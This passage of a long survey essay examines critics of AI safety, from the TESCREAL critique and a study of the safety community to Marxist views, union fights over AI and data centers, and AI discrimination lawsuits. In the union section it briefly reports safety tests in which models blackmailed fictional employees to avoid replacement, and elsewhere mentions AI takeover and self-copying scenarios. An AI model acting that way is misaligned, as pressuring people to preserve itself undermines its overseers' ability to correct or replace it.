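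Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as a bundle because the later ones grew out of the earlier ones and many people belong to several. They also see in them a common picture of the future, in which superintelligence will either bring utopia, with immortality, space colonies and trillions of happy people in simulated worlds, or kill everyone by default.

The link to eugenics is through transhumanism. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and governments that adopted their ideas sterilized people by force. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leader of the British Eugenics Society. A second wave of eugenics developed around genetic technology and relied on parents' choices instead of state coercion. Ahmed cites as an example Bostrom's 2014 book "Superintelligence",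 a founding text of AI safety, which considers how society might raise intelligence through embryo selection. Transhumanists want to go beyond improving the species and create a "posthuman" successor.

In the DAIR summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' attitudes survive along with their goals, and that these attitudes (racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism) lead to AI systems that harm marginalized groups. They say that people in the movement use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

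Torres connects the ideas to the companies through particular people. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were involved in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that superintelligence will kill everyone, helped DeepMind find funding, and Altman has credited him with drawing many people into the field, including Altman himself. Torres thinks almost nobody would be talking about general AI now without these ideologies.

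Two of Torres's points about vocabulary are easy to check. Longtermist writers often define an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently prevents a vast and flourishing future, so it need not involve anyone's death. Some also count any of our descendants as "humanity", so *Homo sapiens* could vanish without that counting as human extinction. Someone who hears "preventing extinction is a priority" on the news is unlikely to understand it this way.

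Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems for defined tasks. Engineers can test a program that diagnoses one disease because they know what it should do and for which patients, but nobody can write such a test for a system meant to do everything. This argument about testing is the strongest part of the paper, and it does not depend on the paper's claims about Huxley and eugenics.

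### Whether origins matter

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Huxley's views on breeding have no bearing on whether a company could shut down an AI system that had copied itself onto other computers. The fear of losing control also has more than one origin. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, decades before transhumanists organized as a movement in the late 1980s, that the catastrophe of machines' "dominance" came nearer as they became more capable.

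Another objection is that people who work on AI safety hold varied views. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything about Silicon Valley. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but there was more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected. Torres partly concedes the point, writing that many employees of AI companies reject these visions or don't know how close they are to them. Torres also has contacts at DeepMind who are critical of the whole outlook.

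The bundle also groups effective accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, with Yudkowsky, who wants to stop. Torres answers that their visions of the future are "more or less identical", and told Hendrix's listeners that even the most extreme pessimists want general AI eventually. That may be true of their hopes for the distant future, but lawmakers have to decide whether to allow the next training run, and the label groups together people on opposite sides of that question.

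Some Marxists don't accept the history either. In *Transhumanism and Marxism*, an episode of Bread and Robots, James Steinhoff, a lecturer at University College Dublin, traces a socialist transhumanism to the Russian revolutionary Alexander Bogdanov and the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. The episode discusses transhumanism's association with eugenics, but also uses insulin and antibiotics to argue that refusing technological help is a political choice too. Torres acknowledges left-wing transhumanists but says they have had little influence on the race to build general AI.

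Defenders of the ideology argument reply that origins explain who sets the goals and who pays for the work. Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress. Ahmed and her colleagues found posts on the movement's web forums in which people advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Ahmed compares this with tobacco industry funding, which researchers are expected to disclose. These are good reasons to demand disclosure and check the movement's claims carefully, but they would apply even if the claims were true.

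The argument about funding is also getting weaker. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere took up the work, and investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Officials may still have inherited their priorities from the philanthropists. Ahmed cites a $20 million pool of National Science Foundation grants as an example of philanthropic ideas entering a public agency. But critics now have to show this influence case by case.

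Bristow and colleagues distinguish the concept of AI safety from the conception that longtermists gave it, which makes it possible to determine how widely claim 7 applies. In the longtermist conception, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of an enormous future population, so even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction can outweigh any amount of suffering today. Gebru and Torres have a serious objection to that arithmetic and to the people who get to decide what the future should look like.

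Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define the field much more broadly, as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They regret that safety researchers tend to describe it in terms of catastrophe, since their definition also covers bias and misinformation. The deaths of everyone now alive would count as harm too, whatever one thinks of the far future. Torres wants *Homo sapiens* to survive and so has good reason to care about safety in this sense, and the call for testable systems is itself a safety proposal.

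Claim 7 is also hard to reconcile with the strong version of claim 6, that companies deliberately talk about extinction to advertise their products. If Torres is right that the founders sincerely believe superintelligence could kill everyone, their warnings are not a sales trick. A critic could reply that the founders' warnings are sincere and also help sell their products. But AI Now and most Marxists explain the race to build AI mainly by profit and power, while Torres thinks these explain at most half of it.

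### Studying the AI safety community

Gebru and Torres are openly polemical. In the same special issue, Ahmed and four colleagues, most of whom had worked together at Princeton, instead asked how the AI safety community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organizational habits (*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, 2024).

They began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was funding effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had noticed the community for years in Berkeley as a small, tight-knit group at the edge of academic events, and she wanted to see how the money would affect it. Some recipients were computer science professors who used a grant to take a semester off teaching and never asked about the ideas behind it.

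Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its safety research, and its prize competitions. The career service 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, told readers that many people worked on AI ethics and few on existential risk. Its job board directed them to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as in governments. Newcomers, mostly from computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, tended to read the same few books. Researchers posted work on the forums without peer review, and others built on it within days or weeks.

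Ahmed and colleagues concluded from this that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, so its ideas continue to spread despite outside criticism, and the community outlasted Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy.

Ahmed's account of the people she interviewed is less sinister than the word "ideology" suggests. She described most of them as "very earnest" and said that not all were effective altruists or longtermists. She has met people who wore the movement's merchandise but told her they didn't share all its ideas and just liked the company. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss their fears without ridicule.

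Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine AI ethics or any other community in the same depth. FAccT researchers also have favorite texts, a shared vocabulary and friends who review their papers. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term "epistemic cultures" in a book about particle physicists and molecular biologists, and nobody took the book as a refutation of physics. Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding a community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. This is fair for a forecast that rests on the judgment of people who all read the same forum, but it matters less for an experiment that outsiders can repeat.

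Others have found the criticism useful for improving the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as evidence of a risk of "monoculture" and proposes a code requiring safety researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders verify their results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

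Ahmed told Hendrix that lawmakers who spend time on speculative risks have less time for problems with tested solutions, which is claim 5, the distraction claim. In the UCLA interview she worried about philanthropies that place journalists in major newsrooms, and estimated that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field. Yet on Overthink she agreed with a friend who thought that things could "get really weird really soon" and did not want to discard all of the community's work, so her position is quite different from claim 4.

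### Refusing AI

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, goes further than Burrell. He made his case in the 2022 book "Resisting AI" and adapted it as an essay, *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022). He describes AI as a combination of algorithms, institutions and ideologies. He argues that governments like it because bureaucracies already sort people into categories and treat everyone in a category alike. When money is short, he says, software that ranks people for benefits or medical care also marks some of them as not worth helping.

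McQuillan calls AI a technology for managing "social murder", Friedrich Engels's 1840s phrase for deaths from poverty and bad conditions that the powerful allow. He doesn't think better data or audits can repair this, because he sees sorting people as the purpose of such systems. He wants workers and communities to refuse them and organize their own councils and mutual aid. More recently, he has called this program "decomputing".

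Few of the others in this group go that far. Burrell told Hendrix that no author in the special issue wanted to stop building technology, though she would rule out systems that are unacceptably dangerous. Metcalf would like affected people to help design AI, but he sees a problem of scale, because the methods sociologists and social workers use to learn what a community wants work in one place at a time, while the maker of a large language model claims to serve everyone. *Power and politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces another collection of critical work, rejects the idea of AI as an unstoppable "megamachine". It opposes corporate control, as McQuillan does, but calls for rethinking the technology's role along democratic lines.

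Refusing AI doesn't require any view on claim 4. If people refused all large AI systems for McQuillan's reasons, that would also prevent most of the scenarios that worry safety researchers. McQuillan and someone who wants to halt AI development for fear of extinction could therefore oppose the same data center while agreeing on almost nothing else.

### Marxists who take general AI seriously

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff (who also defends socialist transhumanism) reject two left-wing views of automation in *Inhuman Power* (2019), according to Khreiche's (2020) review. "Maximizers" such as Srnicek and Williams expect to take automation away from capitalists and enjoy the results. "Minimizers" such as the writer Astra Taylor stress how many hidden workers still keep supposedly automatic systems running.

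Dyer-Witheford and colleagues agree with Taylor that employers use the threat of automation to intimidate workers, but they think minimizers underrate the technology. Companies depend on people to label data, and they are using that labor to build systems that will need fewer people. Data scientists and data cleaners may both be helping to automate their own jobs. The book argues that AI could eventually become part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways and electricity did, and that a few firms would control it.

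Its third chapter considers the problem that general AI poses for Marx's theory of value. In that theory, only living labor creates new value, and a machine merely passes on its own cost to what it makes. Competition pushes each employer to replace workers with machines, but if all of them do it, the source of profit shrinks. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that mass adoption of AI at first seems to contradict the theory. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues question the assumption that only humans can do the kind of work that creates value. If a machine could work as flexibly as a person, capitalism might continue without people, who would become "outdated hardware".

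According to the publisher's synopsis, reproduced by Powell's, *Inhuman Power* concludes that AI on its present course will make humanity obsolete or turn people into enhanced wage workers until the end of the universe, and that only communist revolution can prevent this.

"Inhuman Power" is an existential warning from the anti-capitalist left. It does not endorse claim 4 in its usual form, since it treats general AI as something capitalism might really produce. It differs from safety research over how the disaster would happen. In the standard safety scenario, a system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly, whereas in "Inhuman Power" people can lose even if the machines do exactly what their owners want. An owner could switch the machines off, but would then lose to a competitor who didn't. On this account, solving the alignment problem would not help anyone who doesn't own the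 machines.

Other Marxists have moved the opposite way. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology*, Lohmann (2026) starts from the same contrast between living workers and machines, but dismisses the claim that companies might reach general AI by making their models larger as false propaganda. He looks instead at the energy, water, minerals and unpaid work that the industry takes, and at the use of AI to speed up killing in Gaza and Iran. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* examines the industry's finances from 2022 to 2025 and finds rising training costs, uncertain revenue and share prices that depend on speculation. If that is right, the more immediate danger is a financial crash, although a powerful technology can survive the bursting of a bubble, as railways did.

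Metcalf comes close to claim 4. He considers the transhumanist future too absurd to argue with and expects business needs to keep AI mundane. Portella's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (2026) traces anxiety about artificial life and sentient machines through popular fiction, back to the 1921 play "R.U.R." or, on a longer view, Mary Shelley's "Frankenstein". Like the TESCREAL argument, this history can explain where a fear came from but not whether it is justified. Steinhoff hasn't given up on technological progress. In the Bread and Robots interview, he contrasts Silicon Valley's "godbuilding" with China's practice of fitting AI to particular industries, an approach close to what Gebru and Torres recommend.

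## Labor organizers and unions

"Inhuman Power" warned that workers may be helping to automate their own jobs. American unions have that problem among their own members, since electricians and plumbers build the data centers that run AI, while office staff, nurses and screenwriters fear what employers will do with it. Most of the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies work for contractors, often in poor countries, and few have a union.

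### Data workers

AI companies buy much of their data labeling where wages are low. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that employees of the contractor Sama in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Some of the workers said the job had traumatized them.

Sama also moderated Facebook posts from Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a moderator who tried to organize colleagues there in 2019, lost his job and later sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had done this kind of work for Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to form a union.

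In their 2022 essay "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence", Williams, Miceli and Gebru argued that AI ethics should put such workers at its center. They wrote that researchers had concentrated on removing bias from data when they should have been supporting workers who organize across borders. They also called superintelligent machines far from reality, which comes close to claim 4, that loss of control is not a realistic danger, and a distraction from the people doing the work, which is claim 5.

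Miceli went on to lead the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. It is based on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Participants in Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Germany and elsewhere have produced reports, videos and podcasts.

A moderator's complaint about pay or trauma does not depend on how well the finished model works. Data workers also earn their living from the industry, so they have reason to want better AI jobs, and less reason than office workers to want fewer AI jobs.

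### AI in union contracts

The best-known contract language on AI came out of the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. It depends on two terms in the Guild's contracts. "Literary material" is what a writer produces, such as a script, and "source material" is an existing work that a script adapts, such as a novel. A writer who adapts or rewrites something usually gets a smaller fee or a lesser credit than one who writes an original script.

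A studio could have exploited that difference by having a chatbot produce a rough script and then hiring a writer to fix it at the rate for a rewrite. The 2023 contract prevents this. AI cannot be a writer, and its output counts as neither literary material nor source material, so the writer's pay and credit are set as if the AI draft did not exist. The studio has to disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it. The contract did not settle whether studios may use writers' work to train AI, and the Guild kept the right to argue that they may not.

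The clause protects the pay of the writers a studio hires, whether the chatbot's draft is good or terrible, but it does not oblige the studio to order as many scripts as before. It helps writers most while studios still need a person to finish the script.

Other unions have much weaker terms on AI than screenwriters, who can claim money if a studio breaks the rules. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from contract talks with academic workers, whose union had asked for language on AI that the university rejected. The memo allows Harvard to use AI "in its sole discretion" and the union to raise concerns for discussion at a joint committee.

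AFSCME, the largest American union of state and local government workers, is also mainly concerned with who gets to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution delegates approved in August, the union complains that public employers treat AI as a management right. It wants AI to be a mandatory subject of bargaining, which employers must negotiate over in good faith. It also opposes letting AI make decisions that determine people's rights.

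Nurses have bargained over AI that is already in use. Hospital software estimated how many hours of nursing each patient needed, which affected staffing, and automated the handover between shifts. Nurses said it missed things an experienced nurse would see. WLRN (2026) reported that their union has got some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but has not been able to stop hospitals from using them. In a fact sheet, National Nurses United (2026), the largest American nurses' union, says that at least 15 hospital systems use software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to help assign beds and schedule staff. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes pickets in New York last winter with signs reading "Ask for a real nurse".

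Most workers have no union contract that could include such a clause. Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). They represented about 36% of workers in education and libraries, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. So when unions take public positions, they do not represent most of the programmers and bank staff whose work AI companies are selling software to do.

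### The dispute over data centers

Construction unions have a different relationship with the industry. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. The two agreed to expand apprenticeships and to cooperate on "policy development" and "project entitlement", the process of getting permission to build (NABTU, 2026). OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment. *OpenAI Partners With Building Trades to Support AI Infrastructure Growth*, from the contractors' association GBCA, reports that OpenAI entered the partnership because it expects to need about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist.

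The first project under the deal is a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, for OpenAI and Oracle. NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) promises work for more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices under a union agreement. In August NABTU signed another memorandum with the investment firm BlackRock (2026) and its AI infrastructure partnership.

In return, the companies get political help. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that developers value how the unions engage with local communities: "It's helpful to have us in the room" (*Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026). In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centers. Electricians' and plumbers' unions have since joined OpenAI and the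 property investor Blackstone in an alliance against such bans (Bomey, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, 2026).

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt data center construction nationally until Congress passes safeguards on AI. About six union leaders joined Sanders in April to support regulation, but only those from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly backed a slowdown. The nurses' union has endorsed the bill, but the flight attendants' union had not formally done so by June.

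Teachers are split too. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) runs a training academy on AI with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared beside Sanders but told reporters that the union wanted safeguards and did not support the moratorium. The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, endorsed the moratorium. It objects to an industry that uses up public resources and concentrates power, and in its statement it rejects having to choose between good union jobs and democratic control of technology.

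In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26 near Washington, D.C., defended data centers in the New York Times as the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers. He warned that if unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that labor should unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible.

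Slaiman is right about the value of data center work. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8% lower in June than a year earlier. In July, data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction. An electrician who depends on the next project for work cannot easily turn down a data center job to protect a clerk in another union.

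The warning that the jobs will move elsewhere is weaker than it was. Five states have suspended approvals for new data centers and 14 more are considering it, according to *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), a report in Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists. About 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses. Developers have fewer places to build, so they have more reason to accept conditions. One company offered a Maryland county $110 million for schools and amenities, but local politicians still put the project on hold.

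Labor Notes also interviewed members of nine union locals who build data centers, and many worried about higher electricity bills, poor training and becoming outcasts in their own communities. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, where data centers provide 60% of the local's work, said that sites hire mostly apprentices and lower-paid temporary workers, with almost no fully trained electricians to teach them. The apprentice used a pseudonym because union officers don't want members criticizing the projects in public.

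Conditions can be far worse without a strong union. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) describes migrant builders with serious injuries and unpaid wages. A Romanian electrical tester at a Google site in Belgium, on a contract renewed weekly, had worked almost ten hours when a manager asked for two more tests. The tester did not feel able to refuse, and did them without a protective suit because fetching it would have taken another 15 minutes. This worker has more in common with a moderator in Nairobi than with the electricians Slaiman represents.

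The AFL-CIO, the federation to which most of these unions belong, had tried to settle the matter in June. Its *Resolution 7* (2026) demands that union members build and run data centers and that the owners pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs, but it does not call for a moratorium. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short. AFSCME, another AFL-CIO member, went a little further in August. Its *Data Centers* (2026) opposes public subsidies and asks affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums "as appropriate".

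The AFL-CIO's statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a path on which new technology makes work better and safer, and the federation is not trying to stop AI. In *2026 AFL-CIO Convention Delegates Plan a Unionized Future* (2026), the sheet metal workers' union, SMART, says that many of its members build data centers and that it opposes the use of AI for surveillance and exploitation.

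### What labor's case needs to be true

Turner's argument that data centers threaten office jobs assumes, unlike Slaiman's argument, that the AI inside them can do those jobs or that employers will behave as though it can. Unions switch between these two assumptions, often in the same document. Only the first conflicts with claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold.

| Complaint | What has to be true | Fits claim 3? |
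|---|---|---|
| AI does a job as well as a person, and the employer cuts the job | The system works | No, for that job |
| AI does the job worse, and the employer cuts it anyway | Someone else bears the cost of the mistakes | Yes |
| An employer blames AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway | Investors or voters believe the explanation | Yes |
| Software monitors workers and sets their pace | The employer can act on the records, accurate or not | Yes |
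| A contractor underpays the people who label data | Nothing about the finished model | Yes |

The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, make the first complaint. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to keep driverless taxis and trucks off the road unless they carry a human "safety operator". Peter Finn, a vice president of the union, told Bomey that the whole point of a robotaxi is to get rid of the driver. That is a reason for fear only if the technology can drive. Finn also says that robotaxis endanger the public. But Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless truck company Aurora, points out that trucking is dangerous for drivers. If driverless vehicles turn out to be safer, the safety argument will favor Aurora, and the Teamsters will have only the argument about jobs.

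Nurses make the second complaint. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, said that hospitals use untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and override nurses' judgment. A hospital can save money on a system that misjudges patients, because the patients are the ones harmed by its errors. This argument is strongest when the software is bad, so nurses who rely on it alone will have a weaker case if the software improves.

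AFSCME's resolution is the clearest example of the third. Federal budget cuts have left states and cities short of money, and the union says officials use AI as an "excuse" for cuts to services and jobs that they would otherwise have to defend. Mills Rodrigo similarly says private employers have begun to cite AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can replace the workers. A layoff announcement cannot show whether AI has replaced the workers, since a company that has automated a job and one that only wants to look modern would issue much the same statement. In "The AI Con", Bender and Hanna also treat much of the talk of replacement as a pretext.

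Union leaders often cite AI executives' forecasts of mass unemployment. Critics who hold claim 6, that extinction talk serves AI companies, have reason to distrust these forecasts too, because a warning that software will replace office workers also promotes the software to their employers.

Turner and Slaiman both assume the industry will succeed. If companies stop spending because AI disappoints them, the office workers may keep their jobs, but the electricians will lose theirs. Erlich (2026), in *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, therefore questions whether the boom can solve the building trades' problems and urges their unions to keep organizing.

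### The seven claims in union documents

Most of the unions outside construction make claim 2, that the root cause is power. The AFL-CIO blames "Big Tech billionaires" in its resolution, and National Nurses United objects to Peter Thiel profiting from Palantir, which he co-founded. The building trades don't make this claim in their announcements, which name OpenAI and BlackRock as partners.

The same division affects claim 1, that present harms come first. The AFL-CIO says that AI already threatens jobs and lets companies raise prices for people in certain zip codes. It does not mention a catastrophe, so it does not rank these harms against one. Its concerns also extend to the future, and it asks for a stronger safety net during a "massive economic transition" that has mostly yet to come.

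The federation takes conflicting positions on claim 3. It calls the industry's visions false and its technologies "often fundamentally flawed", then prepares for an "AI revolution" large enough to need that safety net. A resolution before the Washington State Labor Council, *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026), likewise calls many of the technologies "unproven and flawed". The professors' statement warns of "unfixable" errors and "imminent workforce displacement" in the same sentence. Flawed technology could still displace workers if employers replace people with software that does the work badly, but none of the three documents makes that argument explicitly.

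None of these union documents makes claim 4. The AFL-CIO's resolution does not mention superintelligence. AFSCME comes closest to safety researchers' concerns, since its resolution objects that AI systems have been found "even to cheat, manipulate and blackmail". The blackmail finding comes from safety tests in which models threatened fictional employees to avoid being replaced. AFSCME cites it alongside fabricated statistics and biased data as a reason not to let software decide who gets public services.

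The professors endorsed the moratorium to protect "local communities and humanity", a phrase that could cover extinction or just the general good. The bill is less ambiguous. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and a later call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence. The nurses' and professors' unions support a bill whose sponsors justify it partly by the fear of losing control of AI. The unions' own stated reasons are staffing, surveillance, energy and corporate power, so their endorsements show little more than a willingness to back a bill partly based on that fear.

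In a September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office promised to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase combines an objection to the power of AI's owners with a fear of losing control of the technology. The AFL-CIO's delegates had adopted the first argument in June, but not the second. The Service Employees and the food and retail workers' union have signed a statement on AI, published by the Economic Policy Institute, alongside the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter.

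At Google DeepMind in London, staff who belong to two British unions voted to organize and asked for recognition. The TUC, Britain's union federation, links the vote to Google's contract with the Pentagon. The workers' stated concern was what customers would use their work to support, rather than loss of control over AI, which workers inside an AI laboratory might be expected to raise first.

Labor organizers and unions largely do not make claims 5, 6 and 7. Williams, Miceli and Gebru make the distraction claim on behalf of data workers, but the unions do not complain in their resolutions that talk of extinction takes attention from wages. Erlich suggests that such talk may have helped the campaign against data centers. By August 75% of Americans opposed building them, and Erlich thinks that warnings about rogue AI from Amodei and other insiders added to the anger over water, electricity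 and farmland, but does not measure how much. The unions also do not attack longtermism. They object to the industry's leaders as employers and billionaires, and presumably would do so whatever those leaders' philosophy.

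## Civil-rights lawyers and organizations

Unions bargain for people who already have jobs, so a job applicant rejected by software has no contract to enforce. The applicant often doesn't know that software was involved, but may still have a claim under American anti-discrimination law, which covers employers, landlords and police departments whether or not they use AI.

### Disparate impact

Anti-discrimination law covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait, and a plaintiff has to prove intent. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

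The Supreme Court adopted the disparate-impact doctrine in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The requirements shut out far more Black applicants than white ones. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991. The doctrine suits cases about software because it doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. A program has no motives, and plaintiffs can rarely prove its designers' motives.

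Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb to spot possible disparate impact. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests a problem. If screening software passes 48% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants to an interview, the ratio is 30/48, or 0.625, which suggests disparate impact. The software would have to pass at least 38.4% of Black applicants to reach 0.8.

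The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. With 50 people in each group, the software would have passed 24 white and 15 Black applicants, and a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in 20. With 500 in each group, chance would not plausibly explain the same rates. Rates of 48% and 40% satisfy the rule, but with 10,000 people in each group, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. Courts therefore usually want a test of statistical significance too.

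Under Title VII, a plaintiff who shows a gap between groups must also identify a particular practice and show that it caused the gap. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would have served the same purpose. Employers have an easier defense against age discrimination claims, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

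### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only sells software.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the first version of the complaint but let a revised one proceed in July 2024. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains her reasoning. If employers delegate a traditional part of their role to a vendor, such as rejecting candidates, the vendor acts as their agent and can itself be liable.

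Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those of disparate impact. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the large number of rejections and on their timing, since some emails arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. But a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Mobley had shown only that his claim was plausible.

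In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or older to join the age claim. In March 2026 she held that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact, although HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

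Lin has also accepted a theory of discrimination by proxy, in which other facts stand in for an unrecorded trait. In June she allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs say that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, so it may learn to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this and says its tools look only at qualifications.

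In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that they cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Because even a perfectly fair system would reject most people, the plaintiffs need statistics as well as individual accounts.

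On November 10, Workday opposed the class action, attacked the statistics, and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people, that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

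The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people joined the lawsuit over rejections and would report them from both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants. But the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, and without applicants' ages nobody can calculate even a four-fifths ratio for the age claim. Lin has not ruled on whether the software discriminates. She will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

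### Williams v. City of Detroit

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition software returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. Williams had been nowhere near the store.

Detectives showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had seen only the same video. The contractor chose Williams. The American Civil Liberties Union's case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, says a detective then obtained a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak this evidence was. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

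The lineup seemed to confirm the match but added almost no evidence. The software searches a database for the face most like the one in the picture, so a witness who compares that picture with a row of photos will probably choose the same face. The ACLU calls this "a rigged lineup" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

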